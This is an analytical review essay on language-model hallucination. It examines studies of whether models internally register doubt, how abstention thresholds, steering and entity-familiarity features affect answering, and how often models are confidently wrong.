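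They support this with an earlier experiment using a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. The oracle let no false answers through on questions about philosophers and US rivers. Without the oracle, the model kept giving false answers, even after prompting or fine-tuning had made it aware that it could abstain.

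Much of the description is compatible with the decoding evidence. Training on text does not directly reward truth, and Cheang and colleagues also deny that activations represent it. But a model can lack knowledge in the full sense and still have an internal signal that training can use, because a reward for abstaining requires only some internal difference that goes along with being wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge such a difference when they say that unfamiliar questions produce weaker patterns. They also claim that a model can't tell a rare fact from a missing one, which implies that probes should do poorly on obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues' probes did best on those subjects.

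Chow's reject rule has the same modest requirement, since nobody needs to credit a pattern-recognition system with beliefs for the rule to work.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether models have an internal signal that training can use. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those on which it would have made such errors and 29.5% of those it would have answered correctly. That is a lot of wrong refusals, but the two rates should have been about equal if the model had no internal signal to use. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that it had only learned to refuse after certain kinds of names. But whether a name is unfamiliar to the model depends on what the model has learned, which is what the signal has to track.

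The oracle experiment shows that an external check is enough to stop false answers on topics its database covers, but not that such a check is necessary. The objection is strongest for associated errors, where the internal signal is weak and a database could detect errors that the model can't.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "know". Saying that a model knows it lacks an answer could mean that researchers can decode this from its activations, that the model can report it, or that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

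In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model fails to report. They gave versions of the OLMo 3 model from different stages of pretraining a list of nine sentences, altered the activations at one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

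A probe had some success (37.2%) even on an untrained network, because such a network still passes traces of the alteration forward and a classifier can learn to detect them. An artificial alteration is very different from not knowing a birthday, but the result is a reason for caution about probes in general. The classifier learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model received none, so some of a probe's success may come from the classifier rather than the model.

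Evidence that a model can report its uncertainty has to come from its own output, such as P(True) or stated confidence. These measures usually score lower than the best probes. For Mistral's mathematics answers, information about correctness could be decoded from the model's internal states, but P(True) did not reflect it. Training can narrow such a gap, as it did for P(IK), so a model that fails to report its uncertainty may lack the skill rather than the information.

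Neither kind of evidence shows that a model uses the signal to decide whether to answer. A model could give an accurate P(True) when asked and still answer every question, because nothing in ordinary conversation prompts it to make that judgement first. To test whether a model uses the signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model abstains more or less often, as Kumaran and colleagues did by steering.

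## If the signal is there, why does the model answer anyway?

A model might also register doubt and answer anyway for reasons other than a low answering threshold or a disconnected signal. The doubt may push too weakly towards abstention, or a familiar name in the question may cancel a refusal that the model would otherwise give.

### Confidence affects the decision, but thresholds vary

Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones. A question about who won an engineering award in 2010, for example, came with the winner's name, two other people's names and "Golden Gate". In the first phase, four models each had to choose one option. The researchers took the probability each model gave its choice, corrected it with a single temperature, and treated the result as the model's confidence.

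The second phase added a fifth option, for abstaining. The prompt warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| | Correct when forced to choose | Correct / wrong / abstained, with the fifth option | Correct, of answers given | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6% | 69% | 77% |
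| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8% | 71% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6 / 31.2 / 27.2% | 57% | 38% |

The thresholds come from a logistic regression,

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

where σ converts any number into a probability and difficulty is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs. The threshold is the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. These estimates are rough. For GPT-4o, the published coefficients of a simpler fit that uses only confidence put the threshold at about 56%, not 77%.

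Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of any of these other factors. The researchers measured confidence before abstaining was an option, so the advice in the prompt could not have influenced it. Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

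The models also abstained more without distinguishing well between questions they would get right and wrong. Compared with the first phase, GPT-4o gave about 23 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 34 fewer correct ones. Across the four models, one measure of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence the models stated did worse, at 0.53 to 0.60, yet it helped predict abstention in every model even after controlling for the first measure. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend partly on a signal that is hardly better than chance.

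These results support the view that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but they don't show that ordinary hallucinations come from a low threshold. The models were prompted to be cautious, so their fitted thresholds may be much higher than the ones they apply in conversation, though Gemma's was low even with that prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, the model most inclined to guess, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Its behaviour could reflect either a very low threshold or confidence that doesn't affect the decision.

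### What steering changed

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase. On half of them, the model had given its answer a much higher probability than the abstention option, and on the other half the two probabilities were close. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a steering vector.

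They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma answered 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. It abstained on 7.0% when they added the vector at full strength and on 66.5% when they subtracted it. Even at full strength, the vector was only about 6% as large as the activations it modified.

Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Its answers were correct 59.2% of the time when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of them. Most of the answers it withheld under cautious steering were about as good as the ones it gave.

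Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, and about a quarter to a change in how the model acts on its confidence. The first figure is hard to interpret because it relies on the change in the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains by choosing that option. The steering vector also came from a comparison that included this option. The experiment shows that Gemma has a direction in its activations that controls abstention, but it is less clear that this direction represents confidence in the answer.

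Another result suggests that abstention depends on more than confidence. Gemma's activations in the first phase, when it could not abstain, predicted its later abstentions well even after the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence. The extra information did not come from the question's difficulty or topic, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

### Abstention signals that come late

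Before a model writes its first word, it gives every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, divided the vocabulary into openings that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and everything else. They defined the commit-abstain margin as

Δ = highest score among other openings − highest score among abstention openings

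A margin of zero or more counts as a preference for answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones had no known answer, asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing. The margin separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

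The margin is useful because researchers can trace where it comes from. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final margin is approximately the sum of contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks. If the earlier layers contribute +5 and the later layers −2, the margin is +3 and the model answers, even though the later layers pushed toward abstaining.

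Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of pattern on unanswerable questions. Contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the network's depth, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When it abstained, later contributions turned sharply against answering. When it answered, they continued to favour answering until about 90% of the depth, and the shift against answering after that was too small to reverse the total.

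To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block. A gate at 1 leaves the part's output unchanged and a gate at 0 removes it. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, without changing the model's weights. Then they continued the training twice with added pressure on the gates, once to open every gate and once to close them all.

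If a part doesn't matter, its gate opens or closes as the pressure pushes it. Nguyen and colleagues call a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. They call the two groups together the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and blocks.

The labels "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are somewhat misleading. Removing the abstention-promoting parts made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment-promoting parts. In the second case, 31.7% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The AUROC also fell by 0.17, compared with 0.03 after removing the abstention-promoting parts. The commitment-promoting parts must therefore do more than push the model to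 answer. They seem to contain much of the information that distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is what the gate training selected for. The evidence about timing is more secure, because the layer-by-layer totals don't depend on these labels.

### Would a higher threshold be enough?

A low threshold for answering would explain why these models answered too many unanswerable questions, but not why they also declined about 32% of the answerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the parts of the models that promote abstention by up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Raising the threshold would produce the same trade-off.

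Combining the same contributions differently worked better. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether the main model should answer, using the contributions from 16 to 64 parts of the circuit. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins were. A simple weighted sum of the contributions produced most of this gain, while a network trained on the same number of parts from outside the circuit did hardly better than the original margin. On two sets of questions not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points.

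The share of answerable questions that models wrongly declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The researchers don't give a matching average for unanswerable questions, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If the test contained equal numbers of each, which fits the models' original error rates, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined, not from preventing hallucinations.

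This still shows that the models use their information poorly. Moving a threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other, whereas the trained policy reduced both. However, the policy was trained on labelled examples, and HaMI, another detector trained that way, reached about 79% accuracy using the models' full activations. The circuit may be a convenient place to read the signal, but not the only one.

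### Detecting an invented place without declining to describe it

A more radical explanation is that one computation detects a problem and a separate one produces a refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented names, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and about real places and things. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented names.

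The researchers then compared a detecting direction in the model's activations, which separated invented names from real ones, with a refusal direction, which made refusals more likely. The two were nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 83° (a cosine of 0.12). The researchers had built both directions from words that typically open different kinds of reply, such as "Unfortunately" for uncertainty and "cannot" for refusal. When they built the detecting direction from the model's activations instead, the two were still nearly perpendicular (a cosine of −0.06), and steering with this detecting direction made the model refuse less often.

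Galeone and colleagues compared this with the model's habit of enclosing structured data in formatting marks. A single direction both detected this habit and, when added to the activations, removed it. But when they built a separate detector for the habit from the model's activations, it too was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the habit. A wide angle therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is hard to control, as they also conclude. The choice of words also affects the angle. "It", for instance, counted as a sign of uncertainty in one word list and of compliance in the other.

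Adding the word-based detecting direction to the activations did reduce invented answers, from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals on 50 questions about real things. The researchers then rotated the direction by 15° towards the refusal direction and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

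It is unclear whether the rotation helped. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one produced 18. The researchers did not try the unrotated direction on the harder questions.

Galeone and colleagues argue that detecting and acting are independent abilities. Their best evidence is a comparison with Llama 3.2 1B, which had a similarly wide angle but refused every question about an invented name. The angle therefore doesn't determine what a model does. But Llama also answered questions about real places, so its decision must have used information about which names were invented that the chosen directions didn't capture. This is evidence against identifying detection with one direction, but it doesn't show that detection and refusal are unconnected.

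### Medical warnings inside the model and in its replies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a similar gap in medicine. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked it whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards.

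These two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap. The model also raised false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases. If we assume bell curves of equal width, its replies would have an AUROC of about 0.73, still far below the probe's.

Part of the difference came from how the researchers scored the replies. They searched for phrases like "call your doctor", so they missed replies that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. When scored with a more complete list of phrases, the model flagged 72.9% of the hazards.

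The probe may also have separated the cases by how they were written rather than by whether they were dangerous. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Calling every physician-written case hazardous would give an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the model's first measured layer, before most of the network's processing, which suggests that it relied partly on vocabulary or style. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model detected nearly every hazard but mentioned only half of them.

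Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the model's activations. The best result came from steering with a vector based on the difference between hazards the model had flagged and hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but spoiled 4 of 65 correct warnings. They also found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but setting the 20 most strongly associated features to the levels seen in correctly flagged cases changed no decisions.

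A feature can accompany a hazard without affecting what the model writes, so changing the feature may not change the output. An intervention can also fail because the researchers changed the wrong feature, or changed the right one at the wrong layer or by too little.

### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Anthropic's 2025 research summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this refusal. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that features for things the model knows suppress the refusal. If Claude recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants, the suppression can lead to a hallucination.

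In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found related features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, one active on familiar names such as LeBron James and another on unfamiliar ones such as "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unknown people, films, cities and songs, and even questions about a famous player. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer use the unfamiliar-name feature.

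These features come from the base model, but they affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, so the near-total refusal shows that the feature can cause refusals when strongly amplified, but not how much it normally contributes. The change to the weights is better evidence that the model relies on the feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

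This result conflicts with the strongest reading of Galeone and colleagues' work, which used the same small Gemma chat model. They multiplied the activity of a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 and saw no change in refusals. But their feature was in layer 22 of 26, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found the best features in the middle layers. A feature near the end of the network may register that a name is unfamiliar only after the layers that could use that information have already run. That would explain why only one group found a feature that controls refusals, although nobody has tested this by steering both features in the same way.

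### How far the accounts are compatible

A low threshold and a weak late correction can be two explanations for the same answer. When the commit-abstain margin is slightly above zero, either a higher threshold or a stronger correction would make the model abstain. A familiar name could help raise the margin. But in the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the threshold was only part of the problem.

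Anthropic's account and the commit-abstain account differ on what the model is inclined to do first. Claude apparently refuses by default unless the subject is familiar, while the ten open models build up a preference for answering that later layers may reverse. Both accounts could be right, because the models, their post-training and the questions all differ. A question with no known answer, for example, can be about a very familiar subject, so a check for familiar names would give the model no reason to decline.

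The other results are harder to reconcile with a complete separation between detecting doubt and acting on it. Confidence predicted abstention in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, and features for unfamiliar names affected whether Gemma refused to answer. All the evidence fits the weaker claim that a model's activations contain many signs of doubt, but only some influence what it does.

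### Do unanswerable questions tell us about forgotten facts?

Most of this evidence comes from flawed questions, such as those that refer to a missing document or an invented country, rather than from valid questions whose answers the model doesn't know, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. Nguyen and colleagues state that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

The signals also differ in strength. Probes separated invented names from real ones perfectly, and the commit-abstain margin separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.811. Kumaran and colleagues' best confidence measure reached an AUROC of at most 0.75 when separating right answers from wrong ones on ordinary factual questions. Multiple choice may have made that task harder, since the wrong options gave the model something plausible to choose. Even so, connecting an existing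 signal to the decision to answer would probably prevent fewer ordinary hallucinations than studies of unanswerable questions suggest.

Ferrando and colleagues' experiments come closer to the case of forgotten facts. They counted a person, film, city or song as unknown if the model incorrectly answered every question they asked about it, so many of their examples were real. Their results suggest that a model can use unfamiliarity to avoid inventing facts about someone it has barely read about. But the same signal could mislead a model that has read many of Kalai's papers and never seen his birthday, because it would recognise his name and, in Anthropic's account, recognition switches off the refusal.

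## When are models wrong with no sign of doubt?

A model that recognises Adam Kalai's name but has never seen his birthday may still give a low probability to the date it writes, which is a sign of doubt. The case for missing self-knowledge is strongest when a model repeats one wrong answer, gives it a high probability and judges it true when asked. Having the model answer only above a set confidence level could not remove such an error without also removing correct answers that show the same signs of confidence. Estimates of how common these errors are depend on how researchers establish what a model knows and which signs of doubt they check.

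### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model can be wrong because it never learned the answer, or because it learned the answer and gave another one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and five random samples. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers were correct and as ignorant of it if none were. They set aside the remaining questions, about 5% of the total, where only some answers were correct.

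They then asked the known questions again with different openings to the prompt. The mildest opening told the model to be truthful, and the harshest showed it three other questions with wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox. The models got 4–12% of known questions wrong with the mildest opening and 11–24% with the harshest.

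Ignorance was still a much more common cause of errors. With the mildest opening, the published counts imply that errors despite knowledge made up 8–10% of all errors on trivia and about 5% on NaturalQuestions. With the harshest, the implied shares were 19–27% on trivia and 7–12% on NaturalQuestions.

Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for factual answers corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though the difference is partly due to how the researchers chose the errors. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it had answered correctly under a different prompt, so changing the prompt again will often restore the correct answer.

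Both classes of error differ from missing self-knowledge. A model can lack a fact, such as a birthday, and have a clear signal that it doesn't know it, or it can know a fact, misstate it and have no signal that anything went wrong. To find out whether a model had such a signal, researchers also have to measure how certain it was.

### Certain and wrong

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often models were certain when they answered wrongly despite knowing the right answer. They used three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word), the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers agree in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated errors from correct answers. Even so, 9–43% of the errors counted as certain, depending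 on the model, dataset and measure.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range, 10–40%, with prompts that included one written as a child asking for help with a school project. Mistral's base model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers. The chat version assigned at least 0.9 to about the same share. The sharpening that Moon measured after preference optimisation would produce this increase.

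Errors made with certainty despite knowledge are at most about 4% of all errors, if errors despite knowledge are at most about 10% of the total and at most 43% of those are made with certainty. They are also not the strongest evidence that models lack self-knowledge, because the model could produce the right answer under another prompt. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out errors in which a model is certain of a wrong answer that it treats as true.

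### Does any rewording recover the right answer?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors by asking the same question in many ways. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 rewordings of each question, none with added hints, and also varied the instructions and the sampling randomness.

If any version produces the right answer, the original error counts as a semantic illusion. The name comes from a puzzle in which people say Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of doubt, the error counts as expressed uncertainty. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation, the class closest to missing self-knowledge.

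| Share of errors | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One added instruction invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. Most of the errors that had seemed free of doubt therefore came from prompts that didn't invite the model to express it, which favours the incentive account. But an error no longer counts as a confabulation if the model admits doubt even once, under any version of the prompt. The shares also don't measure how often the same instruction produced "I don't know" on questions the model had answered correctly, and a model that declined at random would eliminate the confabulations too.

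The test for a semantic illusion is just as loose. For a typical question in this class, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, about what a model would get by choosing at random among seven plausible answers. The loose test largely explains why semantic illusions make up over 60% of errors here, while errors despite knowledge made up 5–10% in the mildest test by Simhi and colleagues, who required six correct answers out of six.

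Kim and colleagues also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, a lower rate than for semantic illusions, perhaps because the added text often lacked the missing fact. The seven uncertainty methods missed about a third of the original confabulations and half of the few that models still produced when invited to say "I don't know", although results varied widely between methods.

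Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the set of rewordings tested. Testing one more can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model cannot give the right answer under any wording. In their tests, the labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

### The same wrong answer ten times out of ten

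Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Barack Obama was born, and it wrongly answers "Chicago" every time. All ten answers have the same meaning, so their semantic entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. The entropy is also 0 if the model correctly names Rome as the capital of Italy ten times. A rule that discards answers with high entropy will keep both. Taking a hundred samples wouldn't help if the model always gives the same answer, because entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, not whether they are true.

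The Obama example comes from Cheang and colleagues, who attribute such errors to associations learned from training text, where Obama's name often appears near Chicago's. They counted 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's as false associations, which were more common for well-known subjects. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were false associations and 34% were other errors, so false associations made up nearly three in ten errors. In the least popular group, the figures were 1% and 94%.

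Refusal training taught Llama to refuse most questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it did not teach the model to separate false associations from facts. After the training, Llama refused 28% of new questions it would have answered with a false association, and about the same share of those it would have answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on false associations instead, it still refused only 33% of new ones. These results are some of the best evidence for missing self-knowledge, because the same method worked for unfamiliar subjects.

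*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated errors more generally. It called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and all 15 random samples were the same wrong answer. The table shows how well several signals separated errors from correct answers across four models and two datasets of trivia and science questions.

| AUROC | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
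|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on these errors because the researchers chose errors that did not vary. The fall in the other rows is more informative. Every signal did worse than on errors that varied, although the model's own activations still separated most self-consistent errors from correct answers.

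Many self-consistent errors seem to be particular to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one, although the larger model probably answers more of these questions correctly, which would reduce the overlap. Tan and colleagues mention common misconceptions as a possible cause but did not test this. A model may repeat a falsehood that appears often in its training text, but if this caused most self-consistent errors, models trained on similar text should share them. Errors particular to one model would also explain why a second model helps to detect them, although a check by another model is not self-knowledge.

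### How much does a model's confidence reveal?

Even when a model shows some doubt, the doubt may reveal little about which answers are wrong. Metacognitive efficiency measures how much of the available information about correctness a model's confidence captures. Psychologists usually calculate it by comparing how well people judge their answers with how well they perform the task, but the standard formula requires a choice between two options. For open questions, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used a formula from information theory instead:

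efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. An efficiency of 0 means that confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and 1 means that every error can be identified from the confidence.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, so the initial uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 1 bit. It gives 50 answers with high confidence, 40 of them right, and 50 with low confidence, 10 of them right. Knowing the model's confidence reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, an efficiency of 28%. The AUROC is 0.8, so a fairly useful signal can have low efficiency.

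Cacioli tested four small models and measured their confidence in each answer as the average log-probability of its words. The results here come from the July 2026 revision of the study, which was first published in March.

| | Accuracy, trivia | Efficiency, trivia | Efficiency, NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% | 26.3% | 15.7% |
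| Mistral 7B, chat | 56.0% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 62.7% | 15.1% | 10.8% |

In every model, confidence resolved at most 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. Among the main trivia topics, it was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Confidence was more informative in the base version of Llama than in the chat version on trivia, but slightly less informative on NaturalQuestions, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that post-training weakened the signal.

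Earlier versions of the study reported that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence revealed about whether its answers were correct. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that the automatic grader had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's. With corrected grades, the relationship weakened on trivia and disappeared on NaturalQuestions.

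Even when efficiency is low, most errors can show some doubt. If Gemma kept only the more confident half of its trivia answers, its accuracy would rise from 62.7% to 80.1%. Out of 100 questions, about 10 of its 37 errors would remain, compared with about 13 of 52 for the base version of Llama. So roughly a quarter of these models' errors were in the more confident half of their answers.

### Could a better measurement reveal the doubt?

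Someone who blames incentives can reply that these studies show only the limits of particular measurements. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the AUROC was 0.46 for the probability of the answer, 0.62 for P(True) and 0.83 for a probe. A researcher using only the first measure would have concluded that the model had no self-knowledge. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, a probe also caught errors made with high certainty almost as well as errors in general, while methods based on certainty did much worse. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in models' activations that separate correct from incorrect recall before the answer appears.

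Repeated sampling can also hide considerable doubt in a model. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a common setting that makes the most probable answers even more probable. Suppose a model picks its answer in a single step, with an 80% probability of "Chicago" and a 20% probability of "Honolulu". At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 94% and 6%, and ten samples will all be "Chicago" about 55% of the time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, that would happen only about 11% of the time.

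The reply is weaker for false associations, which even the best probe tried by Cheang and colleagues detected poorly. No evidence could count against the reply if every failure to find doubt only shows that researchers need a better probe. A probe's success may also come partly from its labelled training examples. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69–0.79, still well above chance.

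### Making the claim testable

To test the claim that a model has no self-knowledge about certain errors, researchers should specify the errors and the signals in advance. They should not select the errors using a signal they plan to test, as happens when semantic entropy is tested on errors chosen because the model's answer never varies. They should also compare the errors with correct answers about equally familiar subjects, and test probes on topics the probes weren't trained on. The claim would have strong support if every signal stayed close to 0.5, the chance level, on these errors while the same methods worked on other errors. It would be refuted if even one signal reliably separated these errors from correct answers.

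*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes one part of such a test. It assesses whether a response was appropriate given the information available to the model, under conditions fixed before the experiment. One kind of question asks for a value that is missing from a supplied document. Such questions establish the model's ignorance without relying on its answers, but they don't cover cases where the model holds a false belief.

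To study false beliefs, researchers could invent facts, mark each one true or false in an answer key the model never sees, and train the model on all of them. If the true and false facts appeared equally often and in the same wording, nothing in the model could reveal which were false. A probe that seemed to separate them on new examples would have to be detecting a flaw in the experiment. Researchers could then make the false facts rarer, or contradict them in some documents, and measure how much conflicting evidence it takes for the model to show doubt.

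### How much hallucination could this explain?

None of these studies directly measures the share of errors with no signal of doubt, but together they suggest a range. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 4% of errors were still confabulations after the invitation to say "I don't know". That figure may be too low, because a single admission of doubt was enough for an error to stop counting as a confabulation. False associations, for which the signals are weak but not always absent, made up 14–16% of errors and nearly 30% of those about popular subjects. For small models answering short factual questions, a reasonable estimate is that missing self-knowledge, strictly defined as having no usable signal, explains about 5–15% of errors. Many of the other errors have a signal that is too weak to filter them out without also losing correct answers.

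Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of errors in stronger models. Tan and colleagues found that as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much less common, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 5 self-consistent ones per 100 questions, and a larger model makes 5 of each. The self-consistent share rises from one in seven to one in two, although the larger model makes far fewer errors overall.

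## Does a model guess less when told what a wrong answer costs?

If a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful and gives them only because guessing is usually rewarded, it should start declining them when the prompt states a penalty for errors, beginning with the least certain. If the penalty rises and the model's confidence in each answer stays the same, it should never answer a question it declined before.

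According to Moon, a model can follow such a rule only if it has the option to abstain, applies the threshold to its probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it. A model without self-knowledge fails the third requirement because it has no such estimate, and a model that has an estimate but doesn't use it fails too. A model that guesses only because guessing is rewarded meets all three requirements, so it should follow the rule.

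### Leading models respond to the penalty, but not enough

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, giving them confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. These are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, but they worded the rule as a reward for abstaining. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

Unless stating the rule also improved their answers, all four models used the extra abstentions to withhold more wrong answers than correct ones. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the score by 3 points per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok 4. Withholding answers at random would have lowered the scores, because without the rule every model scored above zero, which means it gave more correct answers than wrong ones.

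At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored worse than a program that always abstains, which would get zero. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 75% threshold were correct, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the scores would look the same if the models accurately estimated their chances of being right and applied too low a threshold.

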